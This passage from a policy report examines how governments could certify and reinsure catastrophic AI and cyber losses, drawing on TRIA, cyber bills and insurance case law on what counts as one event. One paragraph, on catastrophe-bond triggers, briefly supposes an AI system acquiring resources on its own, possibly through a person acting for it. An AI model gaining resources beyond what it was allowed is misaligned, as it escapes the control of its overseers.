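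Under their bill, the Treasury secretary could certify a catastrophic cyberattack once losses under cyber cover exceeded $10 billion, or seemed reasonably likely to. Title IV would also require the secretary to issue a "certification of attribution" within 90 days of such an attack, naming those primarily responsible and stating whether they acted for a foreign nation. If the secretary could not identify them with reasonable certainty, the secretary would state this in the certification and set a date, at most 90 days later, for a final answer.

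The bill would write the existing Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center into law and have it support the secretary. The secretary would also consult the Director of National Intelligence about protecting secret sources. No court could review the certificate, and insurers joining the programme would have to accept it as conclusive.

For NotPetya, the two periods would have ended on 24 December 2017, about seven weeks before governments publicly blamed Russia. By then, the secretary would have had to name Russia or certify that the attacker could not be identified. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier than they said, so a legal duty might have led to an earlier statement. But the 90 days run from the attack rather than its discovery, so there could be too little time if intruders stay hidden.

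Title V makes the certificate less important for payment. It would prevent participating insurers from using war exclusions to refuse cyber claims, so they would generally have to pay whether the attackers were criminals or soldiers. Cunningham and Talesh acknowledge that the two measures overlap and that lawmakers might need only one. Cancelling the exclusions seems the better choice for a public trigger, because payment would not depend on identifying the attackers, who may never be known.

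Critics of binding certificates fear that officials would name attackers for political reasons, or that litigants would lose a fair chance to contest the evidence. Cunningham and Talesh reply that the government has the best evidence and good reason to protect taxpayers' money. But if a scheme released the government from paying when it blamed a foreign state, the government would have a financial reason to blame one. Title V largely removes that conflict by making insurers pay either way. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, and Microsoft have favoured bodies that involve several governments or private experts.

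Extending Title IV to AI would raise another problem because the certificate names attackers, not models or deployers. Congress could add those details, but a finding that a developer's model caused a disaster could ruin the company. Insurers would have accepted the certificate in return for public money, but the developer might not have agreed to anything. A fair version would bind insurers and policyholders in disputes about cover and let the developer contest the finding in court.

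### What certification does to lawsuits

Section 107 of TRIA deals with which court hears victims' lawsuits, not who is liable. The Treasury rule applying it, reproduced on FindLaw, creates a federal claim for property damage, injury or death resulting from a certified act. With limited exceptions, this is the only claim victims can bring. Within 90 days of certification, a panel of federal judges must choose one federal district court, or several if necessary, to hear all the cases.

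The U.S. Congress left most of the substance to state law, so the chosen court applies the law of the state where the act occurred, unless that law conflicts with federal law. The section does not limit the liability of anyone who knowingly took part in or helped with the attack. Punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, do not count as insured losses.

Survivors of the AI-assisted bombing of a rail terminal could therefore still sue the model's developer for carelessness, but only in the chosen federal court. The secretary's certificate would establish that the bombing was terrorism under TRIA. The survivors would still have to prove that the model helped the bombers and that the developer should have prevented it.

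Combining the cases could be especially useful with AI. A single judge could order developers, deployers and software suppliers to hand over their logs, and could reach one finding about which model was involved. If courts in 20 states heard the container owners' claims separately, one might blame the planning model and another the command model. Congress could copy section 107 into an AI law without copying the definition of terrorism.

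Section 107 might not have helped Merck. Merck's dispute was with its own insurers over what their contracts meant, while section 107 seems aimed at people suing those they blame for the harm. To resolve both kinds of dispute quickly, an AI law would have to address policy exclusions separately.

### Paying first and assigning responsibility later

A government could pay property insurers once it had certified the event, then investigate who was responsible. It could try to recover the money through subrogation, the right of someone who pays for a loss to claim the money from whoever caused it. TRIA already gives the federal government that right for its payments.

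Congress has separated compensation from blame before. Its law to compensate victims of the 11 September 2001 terrorist attacks and keep the airlines in business took effect eleven days later. *The September 11 2001 Terrorist Attack and Litigation Aftermath*, a lawyers' account of the litigation, describes how the law also created an exclusive federal claim for lawsuits over the attacks. Victims who applied to the law's compensation fund did not have to prove that an airline was at fault, but they generally gave up the right to sue one. The precedent is imperfect for AI because everyone knew within hours which aircraft were involved and Congress wrote the law after the disaster.

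Suppose the government pays $1.2 billion of the $2 billion loss from the spoiled containers, and cargo insurers bear the other $800 million. Three years later, a court finds the software company liable, but its assets and insurance yield only $500 million. If the government and the insurers share that in proportion to what they paid, the government receives $300 million and the insurers $200 million. If the insurers have first claim, they receive all $500 million. The statute should settle in advance how recoveries are divided, because the division affects what insurers charge.

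The government could also lose the money it recovers. Suppose the software company's liability insurer pays the $500 million, and the public scheme reimburses 60 percent of liability losses too. The government would then pay that insurer $300 million, the same amount it had just recovered. The scheme would also count $2 billion of damage as $2.5 billion of insured losses. To prevent both problems, the liability layer should exclude claims to recover property losses that the scheme has already shared.

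Paying first works badly if a later finding about the attackers can cancel the payment. A scheme that excluded state attacks might have paid insurers for NotPetya in late 2017 and demanded the money back in February 2018. Insurers that expected this would hold back money or delay paying customers. The cyber backstop proposed by FDD excludes acts of war, so it could have this problem. Under a safer rule, later findings could change whom the government can pursue, but insurers would keep what they received.

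The main drawback is that the government may never recover much of what it pays out. Foreign attackers rarely pay damages, and a small developer could go bankrupt. Companies might also take less care if they expected public money to arrive before anyone asked what they had done. Recovery claims and risk-based fees would help, but only with companies that investigators can identify and that can pay.

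Investigators would also need the evidence preserved after the insurers were paid. The law could require developers and deployers to preserve their logs as soon as the government announced a review, and penalize any company that destroyed them. The penalty should fall on that company, not on the owner of the spoiled goods.

These arguments favour paying for property losses before establishing who was responsible. Developers' liability cover cannot work that way and still be liability cover, because the insurer owes money only if the developer does. If legislators want injured people paid before a court has identified the responsible developer, they would need a compensation fund like the one Congress created in 2001, with its own rules on who can claim and whether claimants can still sue.

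## How large must the loss be, and what counts as one event?

A scheme that pays before anyone has established who was responsible relies on the size of the loss to exclude ordinary failures. It usually uses two thresholds, a certification floor for the event and a program trigger for the industry's losses. TRIA sets them at $5 million and $200 million, so the Treasury secretary could certify an attack that cost insurers $60 million, but the government would probably owe nothing for it. The government might owe something if there were other attacks that year, because the trigger, as the Federal Insurance Office defines it, counts the combined losses from all certified attacks in a calendar year.

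Certification can have legal effects even when no public money is paid. In the United States it moves victims' lawsuits to a designated federal court, and in Australia a minister's declaration cancels terrorism exclusions. The floor therefore determines which events are serious enough to have these legal effects, while the trigger determines when insurers need public money.

### Setting the two figures

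A floor of $5 million would be far too low for AI. One wholesaler in the earlier example lost $40 million when an agent corrupted its records, so a single company's loss could qualify. If certification cancelled AI exclusions, policyholders across the country would ask for it, and the certifier would spend most of its time on small cases. With a floor of $10 billion, by contrast, a failure that cost $6 billion would leave every exclusion in force, and the certifier could not act on a larger failure until somebody had produced a convincing estimate of the total loss.

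If the trigger is too low, the government sells cover that private reinsurers would have sold, and insurers have less reason to limit how many of their customers depend on one model. If the trigger is too high, small insurers may fail before public money arrives. The trigger level matters less to large insurers because their own retentions are usually higher.

A trigger can also make a small difference in industry losses cause a large jump in payments. Under TRIA, the small insurer in the earlier example receives $80 million if the industry has lost $201 million, and nothing if it has lost $199 million. This gives everyone involved a strong interest in the last few claims. A legislature could reduce the jump by phasing in the payments, for example from nothing at $150 million in industry losses to the full amount at $250 million. The same $2 million difference would then change the insurer's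 payment by $1.6 million instead of $80 million.

Existing proposals use very different figures. Cunningham and Talesh would let the Treasury secretary certify a cyberattack once losses passed $10 billion, while Trout and colleagues use $50 billion as a rule of thumb for "societal-scale" risk. FDD gives no figure for its cyber scheme but wants a trigger that responds to "small but correlated catastrophes". It would have the Treasury set insurers' retentions by regulation so that officials could adjust them as the market changed. That seems sensible for AI too, since nobody has the loss data to choose a lasting figure now, and a number in a statute can go unchanged for a long time, as TRIA's floor has. Any adjustment should apply only to events that occur after it is made.

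FDD would replace certification with a trigger based on total industry losses. But American insurers paid about $3 billion in cyber claims in 2023, so a trigger of $2 billion a year that counted every claim would have released public money that year without any catastrophe. Because FDD wants the government to pay only for correlated, market-wide events, someone would still have to decide which claims came from such an event.

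### Which losses count

Under a rule that the US Treasury adopted in 2021, amounts that insurers do not pay because of exclusions or deductibles still count towards TRIA's floor. If terrorists did $8 million of damage to a factory with a $4 million deductible, the insurer would pay only $4 million, but the whole $8 million would count. The rule makes certification depend less on how victims are insured, although what the government pays still depends on what insurers owe.

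The same division would suit AI, which insurers are increasingly excluding from their policies. Suppose a faulty model does $3 billion of damage, but insurers have excluded AI from most of the policies involved and owe only $200 million. If the floor is $1 billion and counts only what insurers owe, the exclusions prevent certification, even if the law would cancel them once the event was certified. Counting the excluded losses toward the floor would avoid this problem.

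Losses with no insurance are harder to include because no claims adjuster has examined them, and the companies that suffered them may exaggerate in the hope of other public help. A certifier could use a rough estimate of these losses to decide whether a disaster passes the floor, which will often be obvious. Using the same estimate for the program trigger would be unwise, since a guess about uninsured companies could then release billions of dollars to insurers whose own losses were modest.

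Deaths add little to total insured losses, at least at first. Workers' compensation pays fairly quickly when employees die at work, but if a model's bad medical advice killed 300 people at home, their families might wait years for a liability settlement. The insured loss could be close to zero on the day the official had to decide. A statute could let an event pass the floor on either money or casualties, as the nuclear rules do by accepting five deaths or hospital admissions as sufficient harm. This would add little to the reinsurance layer's costs, because the layer would still pay nothing until insurers had claims to pay.

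Counting foreign losses would measure the disaster more fully, but it could leave domestic taxpayers paying for damage abroad. A model can fail in forty countries at once, and an American insurer with customers in many of them may lose far more than its domestic losses alone. If ten countries each copied TRIA's focus on domestic losses and set a $500 million trigger, a fault that cost insurers $200 million in each country would cost them $2 billion in total without triggering a payment from any government. Governments could agree to count worldwide losses towards the trigger, with each paying only for losses in its own country.

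The statute should also cover the cost of precautions, as American nuclear rules do for reasonable steps to avoid radiation, such as leaving the area. When news of an AI fault spreads, companies that it has not harmed may switch off their own agents and lose income. A scheme that counted only direct damage would miss those losses.

### Was the World Trade Center attack one occurrence or two?

Even when everyone agrees which losses count, the total for an event depends on which of them are grouped as one event. The best-known dispute over such grouping arose after two aircraft struck the World Trade Center sixteen minutes apart.

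Silverstein Properties had taken a 99-year lease on the World Trade Center in the summer of 2001. About two dozen insurers agreed to provide roughly $3.5 billion of property cover "per occurrence", in a primary layer and eleven layers above it. The destruction cost far more than that, so the insurers owed up to $3.5 billion if it was one occurrence and up to $7 billion if it was two. According to the appeals court's ruling in *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003), only one insurer had issued a final policy by the day of the attack. The others had agreed to short temporary contracts called binders, so the courts had to work out which wording each insurer had accepted.

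Silverstein's broker, Willis, had circulated its own draft policy, which defined an occurrence as all losses attributable "directly or indirectly to one cause or to one series of similar causes", over whatever period or area. According to Mondaq's *9/11* (2006), the definition was meant to help policyholders by grouping related events. A policyholder normally pays one deductible for each occurrence, so it gains when several losses count as one. But when a loss exceeds the policy's limit, the same grouping hurts the policyholder.

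Three insurers, Hartford, Royal and St. Paul, had clearly agreed to provide cover based on the Willis draft. The court held that two hijackings under a single coordinated plan were at least a "series of similar causes", so these insurers owed for one occurrence and there was nothing for a jury to decide. GlobeSt's *Jury Must Decide Occurrence Issue* (2003) reported that the three had provided only $112 million of the cover, about 3 percent.

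Travelers had insisted on its own form, which used the word "occurrence" without defining it. Willis had listed more than 76 differences between the two forms for the parties to negotiate, but the list did not include the missing definition. Silverstein argued that under New York law the undefined word had a settled meaning that made the attack two occurrences. The court instead found the word ambiguous and left a jury to decide, from evidence of the negotiations, what the parties had meant.

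Juries then reached different answers for different insurers. One found that most insurers, including Swiss Re, the largest, were bound by the Willis wording, which made the attack one occurrence. Another jury found two occurrences for a minority of insurers not bound by that wording, which made more than $1 billion of extra cover available. An appeals court upheld the verdict for Swiss Re in October 2006, according to Insurance Journal (2006), five years after Swiss Re's British subsidiary filed the first lawsuit.

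The parties spent five years on a question that one sentence in a signed contract would have settled, even though neither the facts of the attack nor the amount of damage was in doubt. A public scheme would have a single statute instead of two dozen binders, but if that statute left "event" undefined, every insurer would face the same uncertainty that Travelers did.

### Covéa and the closed nurseries

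Reinsurance contracts usually define the event and often limit how long it can last. Menzies (2024), in *Landmark Commercial Court decision on COVID-19 BI loss aggregation*, explains that the standard clause has two parts. One groups the individual losses that come from a single cause. The other, the "hours clause", sets the period within which those losses must fall, typically 72 to 504 hours. Insurers developed these clauses for storms, floods and earthquakes. The Covid-19 pandemic tested them on a disaster that lasted for months and damaged no property.

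Covéa, a British insurer, covered many children's nurseries. The government closed them from 20 March 2020 until July, and Covéa paid for their lost income. CPB Law's *Unipolsai Assucurazioni S.p.A -v- Covéa Insurance Plc* puts Covéa's loss at about £69.3 million. Its reinsurance paid for losses above £10 million from each "Loss Occurrence", which meant all individual losses "arising out of and directly occasioned by one catastrophe". For a catastrophe not on the clause's list of natural and other perils, a Loss Occurrence was limited to 168 hours.

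According to 4 Pump Court's *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance* (2024), the reinsurer, UnipolSai, argued that a catastrophe had to be sudden and violent and cause physical damage, whereas the pandemic was a continuing state of affairs. It also argued that a closed nursery suffered a new loss each day, so only the first week's losses could count. If the £69.3 million had built up evenly over about 15 weeks, one week's share would have been roughly £4.6 million, below the £10 million that Covéa had to bear itself.

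Arbitrators, the Commercial Court and, on 30 September 2024, the Court of Appeal all found for Covéa. The appeal judges held that the arbitrators had been entitled to count the outbreak as a "catastrophe". Nothing in the contract required a catastrophe to be an "event" in insurance lawyers' strict sense. BCLP's *The COVID-19 pandemic and catastrophes in reinsurance contracts* points out that a pandemic can therefore be a catastrophe without being an event or occurrence.

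On the hours clause, the court held that each nursery's loss occurred when its premises closed. The whole loss therefore fell within the week that began on 20 March, even though the nurseries lost income over months. The judges compared this with a fire, where the market treats lost income as occurring on the day of the damage. They also thought UnipolSai's reading would be hard to apply, because a business's profits and savings arrive unevenly and its loss in a given week is difficult to calculate. There seems to have been no further appeal, and the Commercial Court was still citing the decision in April 2026.

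The starting date matters because these clauses can exclude losses outside the period. CMS's *High Court rules in favour of reinsureds* quotes wording from a companion case that excluded any individual loss outside the 168 hours. A nursery that closed two weeks later for the same reason would not have been part of the same event under that wording.

### A date, a place and a cause

In April 2026, the Commercial Court ruled in *WRBC Corporate Member Limited v AXA XL Syndicate Limited & Ors* on whether losses that one crisis caused over a year or more arose from one event. A W. R. Berkley syndicate at Lloyd's had insured conferences, trade fairs and sports fixtures against cancellation, and it paid 174 claims from seven jurisdictions during the pandemic. Its reinsurance applied a $1 million deductible to all losses "arising out of one event". The reinsurers contended that each cancelled conference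 was a separate event, which would have left most of the claims below the deductible. The judge held that "event" meant the cause of the losses, which was the government restrictions.

The syndicate then had to show which restriction caused which cancellation. It proposed treating all the measures a government announced over several days in March 2020 as one event. The judge rejected that on the facts but accepted a narrower version, in which a jurisdiction's first restriction on large gatherings was the event for most of the cancellations there, including those many months later. Later measures that only continued or relaxed the restriction did not start a new event. The syndicate could not include the few cancellations made before the first restriction, because a loss cannot arise out of an event that has not happened yet. 7KBW's *WRBC Corporate Member Limited v AXA XL Syndicate Limited*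 reports that the syndicate recovered about $49.5 million, plus $23.8 million of interest.

English courts distinguish an event from a cause. In a 1996 case, Lord Mustill described an event as "something which happens at a particular time, at a particular place". A cause can be much broader, such as a continuing state of affairs or a failure to act. To decide whether losses share an event, judges consider how closely the losses match in time, place, cause and human purpose. They also require a significant causal link, because almost any two losses share some distant cause.

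One of the older cases shows where that link can break. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, its troops seized the airport and removed 15 Kuwait Airways aircraft. A British Airways jet stayed on the ground and was badly damaged later, apparently by coalition fire. The Court of Appeal held that its loss did not arise from the same event as the others. Similarly, if an AI model exposed its users' passwords, the immediate damage and the thefts months later might count as separate events.

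### One fault and 40,000 restaurants

Suppose 40,000 restaurants use the same AI model to order their food. On 1 September its developer releases a faulty update, and the model begins to order slightly too much fresh produce. Each restaurant throws away about $1,450 of food a week, which is too little for most owners to notice. By the time somebody finds the fault at the end of April, each restaurant has lost $50,000, and together they have lost $2 billion. Their policies cover the loss in full, and a public scheme pays when a single event costs insurers more than $1.5 billion.

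The table shows the largest single event under six rules for combining the losses.

| Rule | Largest event | Does the scheme pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Each restaurant's loss is a separate event | $50,000 | No |
| All losses from one fault count together, with no time limit | $2 billion | Yes |
| All losses from one fault in one calendar year count together | About $1 billion | No |
| 168 hours, with each loss dated to the day the fault reached the restaurant | $2 billion | Yes |
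| The same rule, but each restaurant loses $50,000 on one bad order, and the orders are spread evenly over the eight months | About $58 million | No |
| 168 hours, with losses counted day by day | About $58 million | No |

The damage is the same in every row. The loss fails under the calendar-year rule only because the fault straddles New Year, and a fault that ran from March to October would pass. The fourth row follows the reasoning in Covéa, but a reinsurer could fairly argue that the case was different. The nurseries in that case stayed closed under one closure order, whereas the restaurants placed new orders every week, and each bad order might count as a separate loss. The reinsurer might also deny that a fault nobody noticed for eight months was a "catastrophe", in which case there would be no event to measure.

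A small change in the policies, such as a $50,000 deductible for each restaurant, could also leave insurers owing nothing on $2 billion of losses. The deductibles might still count towards a floor modelled on the Treasury's 2021 rule, so an official could certify an event that led to no payout.

How the fault arose also affects what counts as an event. A court could probably call an update released on 1 September an event, because it happened at a particular time. If the model had always ordered too much, the fault would look more like a continuing state of affairs, which is a cause but not an event. If the developer released five more updates that left the fault in place, the ruling on cancelled conferences suggests that they would not start new events. If each update introduced a different fault, each would probably start a new event.

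A legislature could avoid most of these results by combining all insured losses from the same defect or attack that begin within twelve months of the earliest loss. Twelve months is long enough for a slow fault and, unlike the rest of a calendar year, is the same length whenever the fault began. An hours clause would suit a sudden outage but few other events.

Combining all losses with a similar cause would be too broad. "Use of a foundation model" is arguably a similar cause for thousands of unrelated failures, and an insurer could add them up until they passed any threshold. Requiring a shared defect prevents that, but it makes some losses harder to group. When 40,000 containers warm up on the same night, a property scheme can group the losses by their timing, without identifying the model. With the restaurants, only an investigation could show that 40,000 small losses had the same source.

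### Court awards, measurements and industry totals

Reti and Weil's January 2026 proposal for private catastrophe bonds gives the clearest comparison of triggers for AI. An AI developer would set up a separate company to hold investors' money in safe assets and would pay the investors a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe occurred, some or all of the money would go towards the damage. Otherwise the investors would get it back when the bond matured.

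This would provide little cover at first because it would be expensive. Reti and Weil assume that a bond loses 2 percent of its value in an average year and that investors want another four to six times that amount for taking an uncertain risk, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 percent of the bond's value each year. Five large developers each paying $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which Reti and Weil think could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At the same rates, covering the restaurants' $2 billion would cost $200 million to $280 million a year.

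Investors may also hesitate because an AI disaster would probably push down technology shares just as their bonds lost value. The market can handle large sums for risks that investors understand better. CPB Law reports that insurers and brokers are exploring bonds of up to $1 billion to cover data centres against risks such as fire, flood and cyberattack.

Reti and Weil consider three triggers and a combination. With a court-award trigger, the bond pays when a court orders the developer to pay damages. This is accurate about who was responsible, but victims and investors have to wait a long time. It also carries a basis risk that Reti and Weil do not discuss, because many developers' contracts cap their liability at what the customer paid over the previous year. If each restaurant had paid $2,000, the courts might award at most $80 million, or 4 percent of the loss.

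A parametric trigger pays when a measurement passes a set level. In Reti and Weil's example, the trigger is an AI system gaining access, on its own, to more than a certain amount of resources. Payment could follow within days, but it is difficult to choose a measurement that reliably indicates a catastrophe. A commenter on the proposal asked what it means for an AI to control resources, and whether a fund held in the name of a person acting for the AI would count. An outage is easier to measure. A trigger based on hours of downtime would respond to the faulty update that stopped work at 20,000 companies, but it would miss the restaurants because their model never stopped working.

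Reti and Weil think an index trigger based on the industry's AI losses weakens the incentive to be safe, because careful developers share the cost of careless ones' failures. They would offset this by charging each developer according to an independent safety rating. Individual insurers would still face basis risk, since a fault could ruin an insurer that covers mostly restaurants while barely raising the industry's total losses.

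Their combined design uses a measurement to trigger a payment into escrow, where a neutral party holds the money until a court confirms liability. This protects victims if the developer goes bankrupt during the case. It doesn't pay them any sooner, and it covers fewer disasters, because each one has to pass both tests.

| Trigger | Speed | Accuracy | Main basis risk | Result for the restaurants |
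|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court award | Years | High on responsibility | Losses for which no court awards damages | Perhaps $80 million of damages |
| Parametric, using downtime | Days | Only as good as the measurement | Harm without an outage, or an outage without harm | Nothing |
| Index | Months | Fair, if the estimate is sound | An insurer whose losses differ from the industry's | Pays once the estimate passes the set total |
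| Escrow after a measurement, then a court award | Days to secure the money, years to pay it | High on responsibility | Anything that fails either test | Nothing |

For public reinsurance, the index trigger seems the best of these for slow or hidden faults, and it could be combined with a measurement for outages. Australia's cyclone pool, which uses both weather measurements and insurers' claims, is a better model than escrow. An AI scheme could similarly combine outage records with claims, so that it would not have to wait for a court or pay for an outage that harmed nobody.

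### Could an independent body rate AI events?

An index trigger requires someone to estimate the loss total. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre already rates cyber events on a severity scale, including the 2025 attacks on British retailers and Jaguar Land Rover. A similar body for AI could publish its method in advance, collect claims data in confidence and announce an estimate that every insurer would have to accept.

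It would do some of this work well. For the restaurants, it could take the number of users from the developer's records, examine a few hundred of them and scale up the results. Much of the difficulty would be noticing that there was an event. Lloyd's of London assigns a code to each catastrophe so that insurers can track the losses from it, and the judgment on cancelled conferences mentions 17G, the code for Hurricane Irma. A hurricane is obvious when it arrives, but with a slow AI fault, insurers would have recorded thousands of small claims as spoiled food before anyone thought to issue a code, and would then have to go back and sort them.

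The estimate would also be uncertain. If the body put the restaurants' loss at $2 billion, give or take 30 percent, the true loss could be as low as $1.4 billion, which is below the $1.5 billion trigger. Phasing in the payments would make an error less costly. The body could also publish a first estimate for planning and a later one for payment, though insurers would need to know from the start which one determined payment.

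Deciding how much of a loss to attribute to AI would be harder than estimating the total loss. The body's independence would help only if the statute had already chosen a causal test, because that test could determine whether an event like the factory attack counted. If the law instead covered any catastrophic digital failure, the body would only have to estimate the total loss.

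## Who should certify, how fast, and can the decision be challenged?

Within nine months of the Boston Marathon bombing on 15 April 2013, insurers knew roughly what it had cost them. But the Treasury secretary never ruled on whether the attack was an act of terrorism under TRIA. More than a year later, the Treasury was still telling local news outlets that the secretary "has not determined" that there had been an act of terrorism. It had issued the same or similar statements since the month of the attack, according to Insurance Journal. It was unclear from the wording whether the secretary was still considering the bombing or had never taken it up.

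The most likely explanation is that losses fell short of the $5 million certification floor. By 24 January 2014, the 25 largest insurers in Massachusetts and the state's residual market insurer, which covers customers that others turn away, had received 207 property and casualty claims. They had resolved 96 percent of them and paid about $2 million. The eight or so open claims and any at smaller insurers would have had to add more than $3 million to reach the floor. Robert Hartwig, president of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, thought the losses clearly fell short. If that was the reason, the Treasury could have ended the uncertainty in early 2014 by saying so.

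Insurers were still complaining six years later, according to GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020). Some of the insurers and insurer associations interviewed could not understand why the secretary had not certified what was plainly a terrorist attack. They also objected that the Treasury had never told them whether it was reviewing the bombing. Most of the insurers interviewed feared that if the Treasury said nothing after another attack, they would not know whether to pay claims and might break state laws and their own contracts.

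GAO recommended that the Treasury announce when it is considering an event. The existing 30-day notice rule applies only once a review has opened. The Treasury agreed, but in December 2025 it had no progress to report, and GAO still listed the recommendation as partially addressed.

### Two restaurants and one undecided attack

Certification creates difficulty for insurers when a policy's terms depend on it. Suppose a bomb closes a street and two restaurants each lose $100,000 of income. The first declined terrorism cover, so its policy excludes losses from certified acts of terrorism. The second bought cover that pays for terrorism only if the secretary certifies the act. Only the second restaurant has a claim if the secretary certifies the bombing, and only the first does if the secretary refuses.

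Until the secretary decides, neither insurer knows what it owes. If the first restaurant's insurer pays and the secretary later certifies the act, the insurer has paid a claim it did not owe, and the Treasury will not reimburse it because the customer had no terrorism cover. If the insurer refuses and the secretary never certifies the act, it has broken its contract. The secretary may also never decide, which would leave the second restaurant waiting.

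Most of the Boston claimants were in the first restaurant's position. Fewer than 14 percent of the roughly 160 commercial property and business interruption claims came with separate terrorism cover. Certification could therefore have led insurers to refuse many of the other claims, and the Treasury's silence probably helped those claimants. The state regulator knew of no insurer that had used a terrorism exclusion to refuse a claim.

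With only about $2 million at stake, insurers could afford to pay without a ruling. They would be less willing to do so after an AI failure that cost billions. If an AI law let certification cancel exclusions, as Australia's law does, every business with an AI exclusion in its policy would be waiting for the certificate. Insurers would have good reason to refuse those claims in the meantime, and some of the businesses would run out of money before the official decided.

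### What finality means when nobody decides

TRIA makes a decision to certify, or not to certify, "final" and bars courts from reviewing it. The Treasury's statements on the Boston Marathon bombing were not a decision either way, so in principle a secretary could still consider certifying it today, though the losses were presumably too small to qualify. An insurer that wanted a decision would have little basis for asking a court to order one, since current law sets no deadline.

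A final decision lets insurers plan and the Treasury start paying. Barring court review also protects secret intelligence about the attackers. But if the secretary wrongly refuses to certify an attack, insurers could lose billions of dollars with no remedy.

The risk would be greater with AI because the definition would be new. Suppose the statute covered any "digital system that takes harmful actions its operator did not intend". One secretary might decide that giving bad advice counts as an action, and the next might disagree. If no court or tribunal could settle the question, insurers would have to guess how the next secretary would decide.

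TRIA also forbids the secretary to delegate the decision. This keeps responsibility with someone who answers to the president and Congress, but it means that a secretary with a conflict of interest cannot pass the decision to another official or an outside panel. Such a conflict would arise if the Treasury's own AI agents had helped cause the disaster. An AI law should name a substitute in advance for these cases.

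### Britain's tribunal and its King's Counsel

Insurers in Britain can force a decision. A draft of Pool Re's *Aggregate Excess of Loss Treaty Reinsurance Agreement* requires Pool Re to notify the Treasury whenever a member insurer believes that an act of terrorism has occurred, and the Treasury then has 21 days to decide. Under this rule, a single insurer could have obtained a decision on an attack like the Boston bombing within three weeks.

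If the Treasury refuses to certify an event as an act of terrorism, a tribunal can find that it was one. That finding releases the government's money just as a certificate would, as long as the other conditions for payment are met. The Treasury therefore can't avoid a large bill by refusing to certify.

However, the tribunal hears disputes only over a refusal to certify, and members agree in advance to be bound by a certificate. That is reasonable for Pool Re's members, which chose to join and can recover their losses once the Treasury certifies an attack. It would be less fair under an AI law that cancelled exclusions for every insurer in the country, because a mistaken certificate could force insurers to pay claims they never agreed to cover.

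Pool Re's members have a second route of appeal, on the narrower question of whether a certified attack was conventional. A member that disagrees with Pool Re's classification can take the matter to a King's Counsel, a senior barrister, and the treaty sets out the procedure in detail:

- Pool Re announces its classification within 28 days of the Treasury's certificate.
- A member with losses from the attack has 28 days to object and must nominate at least three candidates to decide the dispute. Each must have been a barrister for at least 20 years and work mainly on insurance disputes.
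- Pool Re and the member have seven days to choose one. If they can't agree, either can ask the Bar Council, the barristers' professional body, to appoint someone.
- The barrister has 42 days to decide, unless the two sides agree on a different period. The decision binds Pool Re and every member, except in cases of fraud or a serious failure to follow the procedure.

Only one such challenge is allowed per attack, but every member that expects losses can submit written arguments. If each stage takes the maximum time and the two sides agree on a barrister, the process ends 126 days after Pool Re first notifies the Treasury, compared with about five years for the World Trade Center litigation.

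This procedure would suit disputes over an AI certificate quite well, because one hearing could bind all the insurers and its short deadlines would limit uncertainty. But a lone insurance barrister might struggle with a model's records, so an AI tribunal should probably include a technical expert.

### The clock in the House bill

In 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would set the first statutory deadline for certification in the United States. The bill would write into the Act an existing regulation that requires the Treasury to publish a notice within 30 days of opening a review (Congressional Record, 2026). The secretary would then have 90 days from the notice to certify the attack, after which certification would be barred.

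The one exception is that the review can continue until 365 days after the damage occurred if the secretary finds within the 90 days that there is too little information to decide. The version that the House Financial Services Committee reported in March had no such extension, so descriptions based on it give the wrong limit.

The two periods start at different times, so a late notice can make the extension useless. If the Treasury publishes its notice ten days after an attack, the first deadline falls on day 100 and an extension could add up to 265 days. If it publishes on day 280, the first deadline falls on day 370, five days after any extension would have to end.

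Slow AI faults could easily run into this problem. In the restaurant example, the faulty update arrived on 1 September and nobody noticed until the end of April. If a secretary under the same timetable opened a review on 1 May and published the notice on 31 May, the first deadline would be 29 August. An extension counted from the 1 September update would add only three days. The damage continued for eight months, so the secretary might avoid this by choosing a later date for it, but an AI law should not depend on that choice and could instead count any extension from the notice.

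The bill's main weakness is that it doesn't require the secretary to open a review. After another attack like the one in Boston, the Treasury could publish nothing, and the 90-day period would never begin. The secretary could announce that an event is not under review, but would not have to. Representative Mike Flood, who introduced the bill, told the House that the Treasury "would need to come to a decision" within the period, but even after opening a review, the secretary could let the deadline pass without announcing a refusal. Insurers would then have to infer the refusal from the passing of the deadline.

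The bill would require the Treasury to report annually on the reviews published that year, giving for each either the certification or "a concise explanation" of why there was none. After the Boston Marathon bombing, this would have produced an explanation only if the Treasury had first published a notice of its review.

The bill would also make certification "irrevocable", so the secretary could not withdraw it if investigators later found that the attackers had a different motive. Insurers could rely on it completely, but a secretary with doubts might wait longer before certifying. In committee, Flood amended the bill to lower its certification floor from $25 million to $10 million for attacks from 2029 onwards.

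### What the Senate left out

The U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in April, would extend the programme to 2034 and move the dates for recovering federal money. It sets no deadline for certification, adds no duty to give notice and does not raise the floor. A Senate committee approved the bill in September. *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty* (Recamara, 2026) called it "cleaner but not identical" to the House version, which had passed by 373 votes to 15. The full Senate later passed its bill, but *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that the two chambers still disagreed on key thresholds.

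The House scheduled another vote for 8 December 2026. Newsroom America listed the measure under the title of the Senate bill, which suggests that House leaders were ready to accept the Senate's version. If that version still matches the April text and the House passes it unchanged, TRIA will continue to 2034 without the House's deadlines. Insurers would then be in no better position after a similar attack than they were after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

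### Who should certify an AI event?

Any of four kinds of certifier could apply these rules to AI. The table gives their likely strengths and weaknesses.

| Certifier | Expertise | Likely speed | Access to secret evidence | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance minister | Public money and insurance, but rarely AI | Days, if willing | Good | The government pays if the event qualifies |
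| Technical agency | AI systems and their records | Weeks or months | Often good | It may have tested or approved the model |
| Expert panel | AI and insurance together | Weeks, if members are already in place | Only with security clearance | Members may have worked for developers or insurers |
| Private body | Insurance losses | Days or weeks | Poor | Insurers may fund it |

A finance minister can act quickly and answers to voters for the cost. Australia's Treasurer declared the Bondi attack a terrorist incident within two days. But that decision concerned a shooting in a public place, and the minister would have to rely on specialists to assess an AI failure. The minister also has a financial reason to refuse certification, and perhaps a political reason to grant it if the losses fall on an important industry just before an election.

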